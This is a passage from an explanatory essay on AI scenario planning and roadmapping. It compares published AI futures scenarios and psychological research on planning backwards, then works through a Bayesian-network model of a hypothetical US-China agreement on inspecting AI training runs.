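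The next step was to average the scores for each pair of values. AGI had an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, while a fast but competitive transition had 0.50 and 0.55. Together they score about 0.62 and 0.53. An algorithm called k-means then put pairs with similar scores into the same cluster. The user decides how many clusters there will be, and Kilian and colleagues settled on four, which became four scenarios:

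| Scenario | What happens | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, and AI improves slowly and spreads widely | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Technology giants in several countries compete, and society can't keep up | 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI systems become powerful by working together | 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | One secretive project makes a sudden jump during an arms race | Before 2042 |

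Averaging the impact scores of two values does not show whether the values can coexist. "Low capability" means that AI stays roughly as it is, and "fast takeoff" means that it becomes superintelligent within days or less. The two contradict each other, yet their average impact is about 0.65, close to the score for AGI with a competitive transition. Kilian and colleagues removed pairs they considered inconsistent or redundant, and report that 1,120 remained. But the 46 values can form only 981 different pairs in which each value comes from a different parameter, so some of the 1,120 must be duplicates or combine values of the same parameter.

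The method also groups events by score, so respondents' fears affect which events appear in the same scenario. Respondents gave the Asia-Pacific region an impact score of 0.66 as the birthplace of advanced AI, compared with 0.20 for the United States and Europe. Fast takeoff scored 0.88 and an arms race 0.86. An Asian origin therefore tends to be grouped with the most dangerous events, and Emergence does take place in Asia. This grouping is not evidence that a fast takeoff is more likely there.

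The likelihood scores are not probabilities either. Respondents rated each value separately, and the three periods in which advanced AI might arrive got 42, 66 and 43 percent, which add up to 151. Convergence Analysis argues that the four scenarios can predict the future only as well as the expert forecasts behind them. Kilian and colleagues describe the record of AI predictions as poor, and they posted their first version in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. They wanted to show a range of plausible futures rather than predict one. The four scenarios are useful for that, but they are better read as a summary of what some experts thought in 2022 than as a search through 15 million futures.

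### Nine questions and five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations relied more on argument than on scores. Its staff cut 25 parameters to the nine that seemed most relevant to big decisions and most independent of each other. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how well AI can work on its own. They then turned each remaining parameter into a yes-or-no question with a definition. One is whether AI agents can make the entire AI research and development process at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

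The staff then discarded pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Irrelevance is a much looser reason for discarding a combination than impossibility. For example, they left out the combination of powerful open models (which anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because they thought the combination unlikely. This is defensible for a policy exercise, but it biases the selection against open models. The final set is a little more balanced, since open models keep prices low in one of the happier endings.

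Some exclusions don't follow from the definitions. A "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a "narrow" American lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The centre ruled out combining the two without an international agreement, but both are true if the front-runner is Chinese, because the best American developer is then behind. The rule therefore excludes a future in which China is far ahead.

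The staff grouped what was left into about ten stories, wrote them year by year and asked 20 experts for comments. They had expected an arms race to end in acute conflict, but some of the feedback suggested a long standoff instead, so the scenario got both endings. The set published in July 2025 has five scenarios with two endings each:

- **Plateau**: AI reaches technical limits and becomes useful in narrower ways.
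- **Big AI**: A few companies control capable AI agents.
- **Arms Race**: The United States and China compete for strategic advantage.
- **Diplomacy**: An accident or strong evidence of danger brings governments together.
- **Takeoff**: AI automates its own development.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* reduces the choice of scenarios for readers to two variables, the speed of AI progress (fast or levelling off) and its concentration (one dominant actor or several). These give only four combinations, so the nine questions are still needed to explain why there are five scenarios.

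### Comparing finished roadmaps

The simplest way to compare roadmaps is to put them on the same timeline and mark the milestones they share. The earliest point where they diverge shows how long a government can wait before it has to know which future it is in.

The Centre for Future Generations gave several scenarios the same opening to make them easier to compare. Plateau's two endings are identical until mid-2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI finishes a training run with five times more computing power than any public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, and investors leave. In the other, the training run succeeds, a rival releases an open model that is nearly as good, and outsiders break the open model's safeguards in December 2027, followed by a wave of automated hacking. A government that waited for the result of the training run before improving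 its cyber defences would have about six months, which is probably too little, so it would have to start while the endings still looked the same.

The inspection group can mark the forks between its four end states in the same way:

| Fork | End state that separates here | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 2029: Does progress stall? | Quiet years | New models hardly beat old ones despite far more computing power |
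| 2031: Is one country far ahead? | Dominance | The other country takes over a year to match the leader's best model |
| 2033: Do both countries let inspectors in? | Open race or inspected AI | Foreign inspectors check a very large run in a working data centre |

A useful sign is common on one route and rare on the others. The group would learn little from heavy spending on data centres in 2030, because it could lead to dominance, an open race or inspected AI. Two of the British government's scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, show how easy it is to choose a bad sign. AI is equally capable in both, so test scores can't distinguish them. Neither can the stock market's fall in 2028 or the narrowing gap between open and closed models, which also occur in both. Cyber defence would be a better sign, since it generally keeps pace with attacks in Slow Burn but not in Open Frontier.

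### Testing policies against every scenario

A set of scenarios used to test a policy has to leave that policy out. GO-Science kept government interventions out of its first AI scenarios for this reason. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* instead starts its test by writing the policy into a single scenario.

In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, from 2026, evaluators considered more than 40 policies for Europe. They judged how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each one was, and how well it would work in the five scenarios. They also stated their confidence in each policy and chose their ten favourites. The centre kept 20. Here is how it rated four of them:

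| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |
| Build technology to verify AI agreements | Less urgent | Moderate | Essential | Essential | Important |
| Protect tax revenue from job losses | Less urgent | Important | Important | Useful | Critical |
| Harmonise national rules on using AI | Most valuable | Most valuable | Moderate | Helpful | Useful |

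The second row is good news for the inspection group, whose equipment would be useful even in futures where nobody signs a treaty soon. However, the ratings mostly vary between very helpful and somewhat helpful. The centre warns that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. It flagged policies as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in particular scenarios. Even so, the ratings show much more about where each policy would help than about where it would do harm.

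The centre says its policies work as a system and that governments should not pick only the ones they like. For example, a European research institute for AI needs the data centres that another policy would provide. But the evaluators scored the policies individually, which has the same problem as judging parameters separately. Their scores don't show what would happen if governments adopted only half of the policies, which seems the most likely outcome.

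### What if one future is much likelier?

A policy that is decent in every scenario may be far from the best in the one that happens. The Centre for Future Generations preferred policies that work across its scenarios to those that suit only one. It could therefore have dropped a policy that would be crucial in a takeoff and useless otherwise, which would be a mistake if a takeoff is likely.

The natural reply is to weight the scenarios. Suppose the inspection group has money for one of two plans. It can train officials who understand data centres, which scores 5 out of 10 in all four end states. Or it can set up a crisis team to handle accusations of secret training runs, which scores 9 in an open race and 3 everywhere else. If the chance of an open race is *p*, the crisis team's average score is:

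9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p*

This is above 5 when *p* is more than one third, so the group doesn't have to agree on an exact probability. Someone who says 40 percent and someone who says 80 percent can both vote for the crisis team.

Neither the centre nor the British government gives likelihoods for its scenarios. The centre considered doing so, but preferred to have policymakers think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. Convergence Analysis accepts that planners will sometimes need to judge which scenarios are more likely, because few strategies work in all of them. This brings back some of the forecasting that scenario planners hoped to avoid, but judging whether a scenario's probability is above or below one in three is easier than answering most questions forecasters get.

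An option with a high average score can also be disastrous in one end state. If the crisis team scored −40 in one unlikely end state, perhaps because a false alarm led to a war, the group might reject it even if its average were higher. If setting up the team takes a year and the open race can't begin before 2031, the group can wait until 2030 to decide, and train officials and watch for the signs in the meantime.

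## Does roadmapping bring hidden assumptions to light?

The inspection group has found two assumptions in its map that nobody had mentioned. The group had assumed that national inspection laws would let foreign inspectors in, and that the United States and China would still be close rivals in 2031. People who build scenarios often hope for discoveries like these. The Government Office for Science, for example, published its AI scenarios partly to help policymakers "test assumptions".

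An arrow on a roadmap is a short argument, and any unstated reason it depends on is a hidden assumption. For example, the arrow from L (national inspection laws) to A (an agreement on mutual inspection) means roughly "both governments can open private data centres, so they can promise each other access". This follows only if the laws cover foreign inspectors, which the arrow leaves unstated.

A group can search for missing reasons by supposing that everything before an arrow has happened but the next milestone hasn't, and asking why. Say that L and V (proven inspection methods) both arrive on time, but 2032 ends without A:

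| Why there is still no agreement | What the arrow assumed |
|---|---|
| The laws admit only each country's own officials | Foreign inspectors can use the laws |
| One country is three years ahead and sees no need for a deal | The countries are roughly level |
| The American Senate rejects the treaty | The agreement has the Senate's support or doesn't need it |
| The trial used chips that data centres have since replaced | The equipment also works on the chips of 2032 |

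Questioning the arrows only tests the assumptions behind those already on the map. The group could question every arrow and still not notice that it has left out every country except the United States and China.

A group can also fill a gap with a poor reason. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, AIs find solutions to many of society's problems in the 2030s and governments adopt them, so the scenario has to explain where politicians get the will to do this. The team answers that AI forecasters and advisers become so trustworthy that voters and politicians listen to them, which Astral Codex Ten calls the team's "excuse". Readers can at least see this reason and reject it, which they couldn't do with a policy paper that skipped the question.

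### Proposals that get stuck

Scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project's test of writing a policy into a story, is meant to find the same kind of gap. It is a serious warning if the policy's supporters keep asking what happens next and still can't write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. Writing such a story only shows that the policy meets a minimum standard.

Here are some proposals that the organisation thinks can get stuck:

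| Proposal | Question the writer has to answer | Possible hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Let many democracies develop AGI together | What would this look like in practice? | Everyone has the same arrangement in mind |
| Retrain people who lose their jobs to AI | What if AI can soon do the new jobs too? | AGI is like earlier machines |
| Beat China to AGI | What does the United States do before China catches up? | A lead is useful in itself |
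| Sign an international safety agreement | Why wouldn't countries look for ways out of it? | Governments will ignore their incentives |
| Make AI companies liable for harm | How does this help a company that must choose between a risky AI and losing its lead? | Courts can act in time |

Some of these questions have good answers. A supporter of liability might be worried about criminals misusing AI, and in that case courts could still have time to act. The two sides would then know they disagree about which future is more likely, and could argue about that.

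The AI Futures Project also suggests asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government could gain by cheating on a treaty and doesn't, the writer has to explain why. A reader objected that this breaks down with leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to be driven more by ego or whim than by anybody's interests. The project does allow actors to behave foolishly if the writer gives a reason, but a writer who forgets this could make governments more sensible than they usually are.

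Small policies need a less demanding version of the test, because a modest reform will rarely change how a scenario ends. The writer can instead look for a scenario in which the reform would make a difference, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the original one to reach it.

### Authors who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own plan through scenario scrutiny. While writing what became *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. The team added a crash programme earlier in the story to build this technology. The realisation also changed what the team wanted governments to do now.

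Here a missing reason clearly led to a new priority, but the team may not have needed a scenario to find it. Someone who had worked on arms control would probably have asked about verification at the first meeting.

In a smaller example, romeo (2025) spent three Sundays writing *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which describes the future of AI that seemed most likely. In the story, China can mass-produce fairly advanced chips with its own machines by late 2027. This assumes that Chinese engineers, by then about 13 years behind the Dutch company ASML, are repeating its progress at twice the original speed. The reasons given include lavish funding, former staff of ASML's suppliers and the chance to take the Dutch machines apart.

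After writing this, romeo talked to some experts and decided that the date was probably too early, lowering the chance that China would get there by then from 50% to 30%. The story also has robots learning mainly in AI-generated video worlds, but romeo now considers three other sources of training data more plausible, such as paying people to do physical tasks while wearing cameras and sensors.

These are real changes of mind about identifiable steps, but the writing seems to have helped mostly by prompting the author to look things up and ask people. Three Sundays of reading about chip machines might have worked as well, although someone who hadn't written the story might not have known to read about them.

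The same idea works on a much smaller scale. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* advises people in AI safety to write a chain of steps from the job they're doing to the outcome they want. One example is a job testing whether an AI could help somebody make a biological weapon:

1. The tests show how dangerous a system is, but don't make it safer.
2. So they help only if somebody decides differently because of the results.
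3. The company that built the system is most likely to listen to its own testers.
4. Biological risk is serious enough that the company might delay a release or slow down.
5. This particular test tells the company something useful about that risk.
6. So it makes sense to work on this test, at this company.

The main assumption is that bad results would make the company slow down or add protections. Someone who doubts this has much less reason to take the job, however good the test is. Writing the chain takes a few minutes, and the tester can recheck just the last steps for each new test.

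The chain doesn't show whether the job is the best use of anyone's time. The essay gives an equally sound chain that ends in talking to friends and family about the risk of extinction, then points out that contacting a political representative might achieve more.

### Experiments on planning backwards

All of this evidence comes from people recommending a method they like. A fairer test would give similar people the same task, randomly assign them different methods, and compare the results. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports such a test with everyday tasks.

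People commonly underestimate when they'll finish something, partly because they imagine a smooth sequence of steps and leave out interruptions. Wiese and colleagues suspected that planning in reverse would disrupt the smooth story. They asked students to plan a task backwards, forwards or in no particular direction, and then to predict how long before the deadline they would be ready:

| Task | Students | Backwards | Forwards | No direction given |
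|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imaginary dinner date | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing an imaginary 12-page paper | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of their own | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |

In all three experiments, students who planned backwards expected to finish closer to the deadline. A fourth experiment also recorded when people actually finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased.

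This helps anyone who wants realistic dates, but a later date doesn't show that the planner has discovered a hidden assumption. Wiese and colleagues also asked the students whether planning had made them think of steps or obstacles they would otherwise have missed. On a seven-point scale of such insights, backward planners averaged 4.4 for the dinner date, compared with 3.8 for each of the other groups. Backward planners also reported more insights for the imaginary paper, and they expected more difficulty in both experiments.

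With the real projects, however, backward planners reported about as many insights as everyone else and didn't expect more obstacles. The differences may have disappeared because the real plans were written in one open text box, whereas the imaginary tasks came with a timeline to fill in, or because people already know the obstacles in their own projects fairly well. The scale measures whether students felt they had learned something, and nobody checked whether the new steps were important.

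Earlier research reviewed by Wiese and colleagues is more discouraging for roadmappers. Asking people for a detailed, concrete plan sometimes makes their predictions more optimistic. Breaking a task into parts can help, but it seems to work less well when the task is far in the future. A futuristic roadmap is detailed and about the far future. Prompting people to think about obstacles also has mixed results, perhaps because people who badly want to finish early dismiss the obstacles they think of.

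Predictions are more accurate when they are based on how long similar projects took. There are no previous transitions to AGI to compare with, but the inspection group could look up how long earlier arms control agreements took to get from first talks to first inspections.

Other experiments found that planning backwards makes people more confident. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) found that it increased motivation and the expectation of success, and reduced time pressure. The research included five studies with about 300 university students in total, according to KQED's *How reverse planning for goals can help students succeed in school*.

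The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* offers the explanation that someone who starts from the goal assumes success, whereas someone who starts from the present has to think about what might go wrong. This explanation doesn't fit easily with the dinner date findings, in which backward planners expected more obstacles. The findings themselves are compatible, though, because a student can be more confident of finishing a paper and also expect to finish it later.

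Extra confidence may help a student, but it would be a problem for the inspection group if working backwards from E (mutual inspection of very large training runs by 2035) made E seem more likely without giving anyone a new reason to expect it.

### Certainty or hindsight?

Advocates of working backwards often say that people explain an event better when they imagine looking back on it. They usually cite a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which became famous through Gary Klein's work on the premortem. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons.

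Klein wrote that "prospective hindsight", or imagining that an event has already happened, improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the narrower result that people gave about 30 percent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who ran the study, didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

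So the experiment doesn't show that people find better reasons. It also compares treating an event as certain with treating it as possible, rather than looking back with looking ahead. A group that asks "Why did the two governments sign in 2032?" treats the agreement as certain and looks back at it. The group could treat it as certain without looking back by asking "The two governments will definitely sign in 2032. Why?" If the benefit comes entirely from certainty, people who work forwards can get it too.

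Having more reasons could still help, since somebody can sort them afterwards. But *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that although premortems reduced overconfidence, they made people more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. If the inspection group held a premortem, it might list a hostile Congress and a war over Taiwan long before it considered that its draft treaty was badly written.

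### Why detail is persuasive

Compare two statements about the inspection agreement:

- The United States and China have an agreement on mutual inspection by the end of 2032.
- In 2030, a false rumour about a secret training run nearly starts a war, and by the end of 2032 the United States and China have an agreement on mutual inspection.

The second can't be more likely than the first, because the first comes true in every future where the second does. Many people would still find the second more believable, because it explains why the governments signed. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983.

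Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a rumour, that it would lead to an agreement 60 percent of the time, and that without it the chance of an agreement is 10 percent. Then:

P(rumour and agreement) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%

P(agreement) = 6% + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%

A reader of the rumour story might guess 30 percent, twice the true chance of an agreement by any route. They have probably noticed how naturally the agreement follows from the rumour (the 60 percent) and paid too little attention to how unlikely the rumour is.

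Imagining an event in detail can have a similar effect on its own. The AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario may lead its author to overestimate how likely it is, because people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic.

This is awkward for roadmapping, because the detail that exposes a missing reason also makes the story more persuasive once somebody has filled the gap. If the group adds a third-country trial to its map, the route to E has one fewer gap and looks better. But if E does need the trial, the route has always depended on somebody paying for it and another country agreeing to host it, so discovering this should make the group less confident.

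Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also warns of anchoring, where a person bases all their later estimates of a risk on their first one. It says this is more likely when planners use a single scenario. An inspection group that started with E in 2035 might therefore keep arguing about 2034 or 2037, even if the evidence pointed to 2050 or never.

### Keeping the detail without the confidence

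The AI Futures Project considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. Its main way of reducing that risk is to write several scenarios, with different starting conditions and branch points, and to prefer policies that would work in many of them. The scenarios can't all be the most likely one, so readers at least have to choose between them. But if every scenario assumes that superintelligence arrives within a few years, reading more of them could make readers more confident in that assumption.

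Authors can also state probabilities separately from the story, since putting them into the narrative is clumsy. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with the line "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". The estimates for *AI 2040* appear elsewhere and include a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A happens. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. Together, these numbers imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe, which is far lower than someone who read only the scenario might guess.

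Asking authors for a probability before they start writing and again when they finish would also help. If the probability has gone up and the author can't name any new evidence, writing the story probably caused the increase. In romeo's case, writing the story led the author to turn to experts, and the probability for Chinese chip machines then went down.

Inviting outsiders to object seems to be the most useful precaution, because they can also find assumptions the authors missed. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, a reader who admired the scenario wrote that it left its political assumptions unstated. For example, American leaders in the scenario see AI policy and relations with China as a single problem by about 2028, but the reader argued that most politicians regard them as separate issues.

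The reader's other objection concerns a line in the scenario about presidential candidates trying out "increasingly dramatic ideas" about AI during the 2028 campaign. The reader asked why none of them proposes that the government take over the AI companies. People dislike the companies, the United States has nationalised businesses before, and a takeover is easy to explain to voters. The omission is a large gap in a plan with more than a dozen supplements. The reader could point to exactly where it appeared because the scenario was specific enough to include a campaign.

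### Assumptions that everyone shares

If everyone in a group believes something, nobody asks for a reason. A roadmap drawn by six people who read the same blogs may expose only the assumptions they disagree about. Even across the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, most players were from Europe or the United States.

One way round this is to collect the shared assumptions before building any scenarios. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, describe how two companies did this with a method from Oxford. They use the term "ghost scenario" for the future that an organisation assumes in its current strategy, usually without writing it down.

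At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers agreed the business was making. Twenty senior staff then worked on eight of them in a two-day workshop. The questions shifted from Fazer itself, such as what would happen if sales volumes dropped sharply, to the world around it. Managers had mostly thought of climate change as a reason to cut emissions, but one of the new scenarios had them consider what would happen if measures against climate change failed and the crops they depend on suffered.

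Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, identified its ghost scenario by surveying and interviewing its executives, who largely expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting jobs. At a workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create skilled jobs or that it would displace workers on a large scale, and had to map events that could plausibly lead to a given result by 2040. The participants included a public affairs consultant and someone who had recently been an executive at a close competitor.

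The inspection group could do the same by listing the assumptions common to its map and all the documents behind it, including that the two countries are close rivals. The group would then need to write a future in which this assumption is false, which is harder than agreeing that it might be.

However, managers at both companies had the final say over which assumptions to challenge. They may have chosen those they already doubted, and this approach makes beliefs that nobody doubts the hardest to find. The evidence is also weak, because two of the article's four authors work for the companies, and neither company tried a different method for comparison.

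GO-Science asked members of the public about its earlier AI scenarios. Their reactions can show which parts surprise or worry people who didn't help write them. Including some members of the public in the writing would probably reveal more, since people reacting to a finished story tend to discuss what is in it rather than what it leaves out.

### What language models add

A group with no outsiders available can ask a language model to play one. Unum told a model to act as an expert scenario planner and give arguments for and against an assumption, with links to sources. Fazer asked for a second opinion on each scenario, including reasons it might be implausible. To check the answers, Fazer had outside experts review the scenario descriptions, and Unum went back to the original documents.

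The companies also used models to turn workshop notes into stories and videos. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this took 50 percent less time at Fazer and 40 percent less at Unum than doing it by hand. Unum's executives watched three-minute videos of British life in 2040, which Ramirez and colleagues say led to meaningful discussion and left less room for misunderstanding. But a vivid video also makes a future easier to imagine, and because of the simulation heuristic, viewers may then judge that future more likely. Unum showed its executives several futures, which may reduce this risk.

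There is better evidence on whether models help people think of things they would have missed. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams worked on a chatbot companion and four on a system for allocating kidneys to patients. Half of the teams could use an AI tool that gave hints, suggested and grouped ideas, and looked up real incidents. Raters with backgrounds in law or AI engineering then scored the ideas.

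For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48 percent more ideas. Raters scored these ideas higher on six of eight measures, including plausibility, but not on uniqueness or novelty. For the kidney system, most quality scores were about the same with and without AI. Govers and colleagues report that teams with AI produced 22 percent more ideas for this system, but the counts in their results table give 41 percent more (138 against 98).

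A group looking for hidden assumptions mainly needs ideas it wouldn't have had otherwise. The model added few of these, though having more ideas is still useful. Its suggestions mostly concerned what AI models might do wrong. People came up with more risks that affect whole systems or build up over time, which are the risks roadmaps mostly deal with.

The experiment was also small, with three teams on each side for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one lively group could make a large difference. The tool used GPT-4.1, and companies have since released much better models, so the disappointing results for the kidney system may be a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would perform.

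The findings about timing may last longer. An earlier version of the tool added its own ideas every few minutes, which participants found intrusive and patronising. They preferred to think for themselves first and turn to the model when they got stuck. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short. A roadmapping group would do well to list its own assumptions first, then ask the model what is missing while there is still time to question its answer.

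A model could also easily repeat the group's hidden assumptions if it was trained on the same scenarios and forum posts about the future of AI that the participants have read. Prompting it to argue as a Chinese official or a trade unionist might help, but an actual trade unionist could tell the group when the model's version was wrong.

### A test with missing reasons

None of these experiments used an AI roadmap. Wiese and colleagues studied students working backwards through a series of steps, but the students had at most a month and controlled most of the steps themselves. Govers and colleagues shortlisted six methods, including backcasting, but chose two others. RAND's workshop on AI in 2045 asked people to work backwards, but its organisers didn't measure what this added.

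A proper test wouldn't be very hard to run. Specialists could prepare a plan for mutual inspection and deliberately leave out ten important reasons, such as why the secrecy clause doesn't stop officials from sharing their findings. Each group of officials would get the same plan and three hours to work on it. Some groups would work backwards from E, some would work forwards from today, and others would just discuss the plan. The experimenter would count how many of the ten missing reasons each group noticed.

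The groups that just discuss the plan are essential for comparison. If a roadmapping group finds six gaps in three hours, that isn't evidence that roadmapping helps unless an ordinary meeting would find fewer.

Each participant should also estimate the probability of E before and after the exercise. Finding a serious gap should usually make someone less confident. If the roadmapping groups found the most gaps but still became more confident, the detail in their roadmaps would have persuaded them despite those gaps.

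This design can't measure assumptions the specialists share, because they wouldn't know to leave them out. To find those assumptions, the experimenter could give the finished roadmaps to people from other countries and professions, and count the ones they notice that nobody in the experiment did.

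## How is a roadmap turned into a structured model?

The inspection group's map has arrows from V (proven inspection methods by 2030) and L (national inspection laws by 2030) to A (an agreement by 2032), and from A to E (mutual inspection of very large training runs by 2035). The map doesn't show how much each step matters, so if the group could guarantee only one of V and L, it couldn't tell which to choose. To find out, the group can turn the map into a structured model, in which the boxes become defined variables and the arrows become numbers.

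### From boxes to numbers

The conversion takes six steps:

1. Rewrite each box as a dated statement that will prove true or false. V might become "By 31 December 2030, inspectors have found at least nine out of ten hidden runs in a trial in a working data centre." The group could post this on a forecasting site, as the Foresight Institute did with its milestones.
2. Label each arrow "requires", "makes likelier" or "prevents". The group originally listed V and L as things A needs, but an agreement could come first, so both arrows become "makes likelier".
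3. Remove loops by dating events. Visits build trust and trust leads to more visits, which is a circle. "Visits in 2031", "trust in 2032" and "visits in 2033" form a line.
4. Give each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. If an event requires a cause, its probability is zero whenever the cause is missing.
5. Compute the probability of the end state.
6. Vary the inputs and see which ones change the answer.

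Step 4 takes the most work. An event with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and an event with ten needs 1,024. The group should therefore draw an arrow only where one event directly affects another.

Safety engineers often use a simpler kind of model, the fault tree. It starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it, using AND where all the causes are necessary and OR where one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applies fault trees to disasters caused by an AI far more intelligent than people, and combines them with influence diagrams to show which interventions could prevent a disaster. Fault trees are good for working back from a feared end state, but the inspection group needs a more flexible model because basic AND and OR gates can't show that one event makes another more likely.

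### The inspection map as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them that never form a loop, and a table of probabilities for each variable. The table gives the variable's probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The probability of a whole history is the product of the entries that apply to it:

P(V, L, A, E) = P(V) × P(L) × P(A | V, L) × P(E | A)

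This network needs eight numbers. Without the network, the group would need 15, because four yes-or-no events can combine in 16 ways and the probabilities must add up to 1. The network needs fewer because the group leaves out some arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. There is no arrow between V and L, so learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. There is no arrow from V to E either, so V affects E only through A.

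The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them. Suppose that P(V) = 0.5 and P(L) = 0.4.

| What exists by 2030 | Probability | P(A) in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and L | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| V only | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| L only | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

The products add up to P(A) = 0.206. Suppose also that E has a probability of 0.6 with an agreement and 0.05 without one, since the governments might get there through reciprocal visits. Then:

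P(E) = 0.206 × 0.6 + 0.794 × 0.05 = 0.163

To see how much V matters, the group recalculates with V set to true and then to false. When V is true, P(A) rises to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, and P(E) to 0.248. When V is false, P(A) is 0.052 and P(E) is 0.079. Proving the inspection methods by 2030 therefore makes E about three times as likely as not proving them by then.

The group can also run the calculation in the other direction. Imagine 1,000 possible futures. V happens in 500 of them, and 124 of those reach E. Of the 500 futures without V, 39 reach E. So V happened in 124 of the 163 futures that reach E, which is 76 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

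P(V | E) = P(E | V) × P(V) / P(E) = 0.248 × 0.5 / 0.163 = 0.76

This is the computed version of working backwards, but it produces a probability instead of a story. It also helps check the story. The planned route, in which V, L, A and E all happen, accounts for only 72 of the 163 successful futures. In the other 91, at least one of V, L and A did not happen on time, but the governments still reached E.

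### Why a likely milestone can be a poor place to act

The group can go wrong by working on whichever milestone is most common in the futures that reach E. Suppose V is already well under way, with a probability of 0.7, while L has stalled at 0.2. With everything else unchanged, P(E) is still about 0.16.

| | V | L |
|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Probability, given E | 0.87 | 0.36 |
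| P(E) if somebody guarantees it | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Guaranteeing L would do far more good than guaranteeing V, even though V happens in 87 percent of the futures that reach E and L in only 36 percent. V will probably happen anyway, so guaranteeing it changes little. An agreement is likely when both happen, and L is usually the one that doesn't.

A milestone can also be common on the way to E without helping to cause it. Suppose good relations between the American and Chinese governments make both E and weekly calls between their AI officials more likely. Say there is a 30 percent chance that relations are good. If they are, the calls have a 90 percent chance of taking place and E has a 35 percent chance. If they aren't, those chances are 20 percent and 8.3 percent. Somebody who learns that the calls are taking place should raise their estimate of E from 16 to 26 percent. But if the calls themselves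 have no effect on E, somebody who persuades the officials to start them should leave the estimate at 16 percent.

Statisticians distinguish between seeing an event and setting it. In the inspection network, both give the same answer for V because no arrow points to V, so nothing in the model causes both V and E. On a larger map the answers often differ, and the group then has to cut the arrows leading into a milestone before setting it to true, because an event that somebody forces to happen is no longer evidence of its usual causes.

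The group also has to consider what it can influence. A dozen researchers could help organise a trial but have little hope of getting a law passed in Beijing. With V at 0.7 and L at 0.2, raising V by 20 points would add about 2.7 points to the probability of E, while raising L by two points would add only 0.3. Working on V could be the better choice for this group even though L is the bigger obstacle.

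### Which inputs matter most?

Going back to the original numbers, the group can change one input at a time, within a range that it considers plausible:

| Input | Original value | Range | Resulting P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(V) | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| P(L) | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| P(A), with V and L | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| P(E), with A | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.20 |
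| P(E), without A | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.24 |

The last input makes the most difference. It covers every route to E that doesn't involve an agreement, and the group has only sketched one or two of these. An hour spent on them would probably be more useful than another hour on the wording of the treaty.

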